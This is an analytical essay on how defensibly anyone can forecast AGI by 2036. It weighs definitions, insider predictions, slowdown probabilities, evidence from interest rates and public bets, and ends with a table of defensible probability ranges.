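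He and Brockman also mean different things by AGI. Brockman's AGI can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, but may still be "jagged", with strange weaknesses. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his proposed test, in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did by 1915. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, set a lower bar than either when he said AGI already existed. He meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

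In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made perhaps the best case for the third premise. He argued that the remaining gaps between AI and the best humans "are no longer intelligence" but know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, according to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026). Shortly before, an Anthropic mathematician had claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's Claude model, and mathematicians were still checking it.

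Wang may be right about intelligence, but the gaps he lists are a serious problem under LEAP's definition, which requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every office occupation. Experienced lawyers and purchasing managers are good at their jobs in large part because of know-how in their particular field. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI can acquire much of this knowledge only through use in real organisations, which change slowly. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Their argument is stronger for medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and trials take years, than for programming, where a model can train on millions of problems overnight.

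Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes a position between these. In October 2025 he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AGI was still about a decade away because the agents of the time lacked abilities such as continual learning, though he considered the problems solvable. He said this before the rapid progress of 2026 and may have changed his mind since. But someone with his knowledge of the field could reasonably hold that view, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 close to 50%.

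### A deliberate slowdown

Under the fourth premise, forecasters have to allow for a war that cuts off the supply of chips, a collapse in investment, and a decision to go more slowly. Such a decision is easy to overlook because many forecasts assume it won't happen. Lifland and colleagues assumed this when they forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In the same post they called for an industry-wide pause, which would make the event they forecast less likely if they persuaded people.

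OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after safety incidents. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems become and put safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman made his prediction of further acceleration the same week. Competition between companies and between countries is the main reason to expect no long slowdown, since each fears that the others will carry on.

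To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster averages over both possibilities. If A is the arrival of the system by the deadline and S is a slowdown, then

P(A) = P(A given no S) × P(no S) + P(A given S) × P(S).

Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down. Suppose also that a substantial slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, and would always delay the system beyond 2027. These numbers are invented. The unconditional chance is

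0.60 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 45%.

The forecast has gone from "probably" to "probably not", although nothing about the technology has changed.

Even 45% may be too high, because a slowdown is more likely if AI is advancing frighteningly fast. Suppose a slowdown happens in 35% of the worlds where the system would otherwise have arrived in 2027, and in 10% of the rest. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 25% (0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 10%), but the chance that the system arrives in 2027 falls to 39% (0.6 × 65%).

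The effect of a slowdown on a ten-year forecast depends mostly on how long it lasts. According to Axios, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, which is too short to affect a forecast for 2036. A two-year delay would lower the chance of AGI by December 2036 to what it had been for December 2034, a drop of about eight percentage points on a curve shaped like the one for Metaculus' harder question. An international agreement that held until 2036 could bring the chance close to zero.

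Metaculus asks whether the event will actually happen, so its forecasters should already have allowed for a slowdown. The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts assume no slowdown, so comparing them with Metaculus requires lowering their probabilities first.

### How well anyone forecasts ten years ahead

A well-founded forecast needs a method with some track record, and few methods have one for ten-year forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, wrote with Dan Gardner in *Superforecasting* (2015) that there was no evidence that political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and a few lucky hits.

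Tetlock later found some evidence of skill in long-range forecasting. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), he and his colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So expertise can help over long periods, at least on subjects that change slowly. AI doesn't change slowly, and specialists can't tell in advance whether their expertise will help them predict AGI.

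Technology forecasts have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel whose verdicts Richard Albright reported in 2002 judged that fewer than half of the predictions had come true on time, but that about 80% of those on computers and communications had. This supports extending trends in computing, but it gives less support to forecasts of AGI itself, since Simon and Minsky wrongly expected human-level machines within a generation during the same period.

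Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that some questions about AI may be more predictable in principle than sport. Leagues use drafts and salary caps to keep teams equal, so even perfect knowledge of the players wouldn't help much. A question such as whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 may involve almost no pure chance, because somebody who fully understood AI and economics could work out the answer. This seems right about the technology, but less so about a slowdown, which may depend on an election or an accident. However, no present forecaster understands AI that well, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over how present methods will develop.

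Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Such persistent disagreement is almost enough by itself to show that the prediction isn't obvious, unless one side is incompetent or hasn't looked at the evidence. LEAP's experts have often underestimated the pace of progress, but their forecasts could still have been reasonable.

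The same report gives extra weight to the shift towards earlier dates because methods it describes as independent agree on it. The methods aren't very independent, because Metaculus users read METR's charts, modellers read Metaculus, and everyone reacts to the same new AI models. Their agreement is better evidence than a single forecast, but much weaker than agreement among three independent methods would be.

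### What insiders know and what they want

People at AI laboratories see unreleased models and plans that outsiders don't. They also work for companies that need investors, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take such jobs. Judging by what happened in 2025 and 2026, company leaders' forecasts were too optimistic, but more accurate than those of many outside experts.

Hassabis's predictions show why insiders' forecasts are hard to interpret. According to Tom's Guide, he said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, in May 2026 that it might come around 2030, and in October 2026 that it was two to three years away. Free Press Journal notes that outlets give different figures for his earlier forecasts. On Tom's Guide's figures, his estimate shortened by at least three years in only ten months. He may have seen impressive results inside Google, but he also acknowledged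 choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously.

An insider's statement that AGI is near is evidence for it only to the extent that the insider would be less likely to say so if it weren't. Suppose an insider would have an 80% chance of saying "AGI within three years" if AGI were coming within ten years, and a 40% chance if it weren't, because of wishful thinking and commercial interest. The statement is then twice as likely in the first case, so someone who previously gave AGI within ten years a 30% chance should raise that to 46%. If the insider were equally likely to say it in both cases, the forecast shouldn't change.

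Insiders' claims are more convincing when making them could hurt the insiders. A company that tells regulators its systems are becoming dangerous invites rules that could cost it money, although it may also hope the rules will burden its smaller competitors more. Published data would be better evidence than any insider's claim, but outsiders still can't see the strongest evidence from Anthropic.

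No forecast of AGI by 2036 fully meets the standard for being well-founded. The better ones state their evidence and use methods that have predicted test scores and revenue fairly well over a year or two, but no track record shows that these measures can be used to predict AGI. A forecaster who gives a 60% probability, defines AGI and explains the reasoning has done about as well as the evidence allows, though a sensible colleague could still give 30%.

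### Interest rates as a test

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should rise if markets expect AI that transforms the economy, whether it turns out well or kills everyone. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, as do people who expect to die soon, so borrowers must offer higher interest to attract savings. In an earlier forum post, the same economists pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either such AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

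A simple version shows how strong this test is. Assume that each 1% rise in a person's consumption makes another dollar about 1% less valuable to her, and ignore impatience and risk. If she consumes G more by the time a bond pays, measured as a logarithm, a dollar then is worth e^−G to her now. Averaging over her possible futures, the yearly real rate on a 30-year bond is

r = −(1/30) × ln(average of e^−G).

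Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year without AGI, and that AGI, if it arrives in ten years, raises growth to 10% for the remaining twenty. The rate then depends on how likely investors think AGI is:

| Investors' chance of AGI in ten years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 7.3% |

The real interest rate rises slowly at first as investors give AGI a higher probability, because a dollar in 30 years is worth most in the futures without AGI, and those futures dominate the average. Low rates would therefore be strong evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as certain, but weak evidence that they give it less than 20%, because other things easily move real rates by half a point.

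Critics dispute the first step. If AI brings new products that people badly want, such as treatments that extend life, a dollar could be worth as much to them in 2050 as it is now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth isn't a single thing. In the discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, one economist accepts that, because of this, nobody can infer investors' beliefs directly from interest rates. But he still thinks most investors who foresaw such growth would expect extra money to matter less to them, so low rates remain some evidence that they don't expect AGI soon.

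Economic models differ even on whether AGI would raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that richer households will control more of the AI systems that replace workers, and finds that rates rise substantially before AGI arrives. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero, and investors demand over 20 percentage points of extra return to hold shares instead of safe assets.

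In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released major AI models. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls came mainly around releases when Metaculus' forecast date for AGI moved earlier. Investors therefore seem to take AI seriously, but the data don't settle the matter, because rates moved in the opposite direction to the one Chow and his co-authors predicted.

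In the simplest model, the fall means investors came to expect slightly slower growth or a slightly smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. Neither seems a natural response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the fall may instead have come from AI shifting wealth to rich households, which save more, or improving the government's finances and so making its bonds safer.

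Real rates have risen since 2020, but AI news can't account for the rise, so it doesn't support the original argument. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have gone up by about one percentage point. Over three-day periods around AI releases, four such estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained at most about a fifth of the rise, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

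In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) compares the present with the American productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and concludes that real interest rates are lower than they would be if such a boom were coming. That boom raised output per hour 14% above its earlier trend over eight years, far less than people expect from AGI. Halperin discussed the same puzzle on the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026).

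Bond investors, then, don't behave as if explosive economic growth were obvious. But someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2036 has little reason to change her estimate because of this, particularly if by AGI she means a system that passes tests or does office work, and she doesn't expect it to raise growth quickly.

### Public bets

People who bet on a prediction have to agree on its terms. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published by Marcus and Brundage on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks for their bet. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide what is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

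Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, including following a new film and learning a new video game. Two require expertise: legal briefs without invented cases, and 10,000 lines of code without bugs. The other four are at the limit of human ability:

- write books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays that deserve an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries that deserve a Nobel Prize
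- turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Even if AI manages all six easier tasks, Brundage wins only if it also manages two of the four harder ones. If the proofs are one of those two, the other must be a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. Marcus could therefore win even if AI outperforms most office workers by 2027. The first 54 people to forecast the result on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. The site's users also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's challenges before 2030.

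The odds may not show how confident Brundage is. He risks $20,000 to win $2,000, which would normally make sense only if he thought his chance of winning was above 91%. But both men have promised to donate their money whoever wins, and the result decides only who chooses the charity. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

A win for Brundage would be strong evidence that AGI is near, but Marcus winning would be little evidence against AGI by 2036, since a forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance by then could easily expect AI to fall short of Oscar-worthy screenplays in 2027.

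Refusing a bet is weaker evidence of what someone believes than taking one. Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million against Musk's 2024 prediction, and an investor raised the offer to $10 million (Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). Musk didn't reply to that offer or to a similar one in 2026. The sum is trivial to him, so he could have taken the bet to show that he was serious, but busy people ignore most challenges from critics, whatever they believe.

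*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250. If humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, Colburn repays $500, adjusted for inflation. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the same terms from Caplan in 2017.

Ignoring interest, Colburn breaks even if he thinks the world has a 50% chance of ending. But repaying double in under four years amounts to more than 18% annual interest after inflation. If he can get an ordinary loan at a lower rate, he should prefer it even if he is sure the world will end, because he wouldn't have to repay that either. So the bet mainly shows that he is willing to commit himself in public. It is also a bet about extinction, which AGI could arrive without causing.

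Bets on jobs have a different flaw, which is that companies usually adopt new technology slowly at first. A forecaster discussed on Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and expected AI to be doing half of such jobs within ten years after that. A critic calculated that this meant losing 5% of the jobs each year and wanted to bet on employment soon after such AI arrived. The forecaster could be right about both the invention and the ten-year change and still lose a bet on the first two years.

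### "Obviously not within ten years"

People who dismiss AGI by 2036 have to meet the same standard. To call it obvious that AGI won't arrive by then, they must show that no informed person could reasonably give it more than a 5% chance. The Metaculus crowd gives just over 75% on its harder AGI question, and even Karpathy's estimate of a decade implies a chance far above 5%.

deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, refuses to consider predictions at all and asks people to show him what AI is doing now. This is a sensible rule for judging a product. Applied to the future, it would rule out his own view that the large predictions are very unlikely to come true, which is a forecast too. To his credit, he offers to bet on it.

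In 2021, Davidson's central base-rate estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%. Five of those fifteen years have passed without AGI, which lowers the estimate to roughly 5.5%. A confident sceptic who now gives less than 5% must either start from a lower base rate or think that progress since 2021 is no evidence for AGI. Davidson allowed for starting points as low as 1%, so such a forecast isn't absurd. But it is hard to call it obvious, especially after so many sceptical forecasts about mathematics and coding have failed.

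The strongest sceptical arguments also don't rule out AGI by 2036. Marcus and LeCun object mainly to language models, and LeCun left Meta to develop a different kind of system. Naam's figures on real work suggest AGI would arrive a few years later if the growth continued. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is more about when AI will change the economy than when it will become capable.

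### Which probabilities are defensible

The following ranges are judgements about what an informed person could reasonably believe in December 2026. They include the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

| What has to happen by the end of 2036 | Defensible range |
|---|---|
| A major AI company announces that it has AGI | 75–98% |
| One system passes the four tests in Metaculus' harder question | 40–90% |
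| AI outperforms strong professionals in every office occupation, at up to five times the cost (LEAP) | 15–80% |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply, including physical ones (AI Impacts) | 5–50% |

The lower limit for LEAP's definition starts from the 5.5% base rate. If the progress since 2021 is three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the chance rises to about 15%. A factor of three seems the lowest reasonable choice given what AI has done in mathematics and software. The upper limit assumes a 10% chance that a long slowdown or another disruption prevents AGI and a 10% chance that some missing ability takes more than ten years to develop, which leaves 81%. One could argue for slightly smaller risks, but putting both near zero would require knowledge that even the laboratories don't have.

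AI Impacts' definition also requires robots. Someone whose estimate for office work is at the top of the range might give robots a 60% chance of catching up in time, which puts the chance of both at about 50%. Metaculus' harder question requires a robot to succeed only once, at one task, but someone has to run the tests. An announcement of AGI requires neither robots nor tests, and in June 2026 traders already put the chance of one before 2031 at 73%.

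A reasonable person could therefore be 95% sure only about the first row, which depends as much on what companies choose to say as on what their systems can do.
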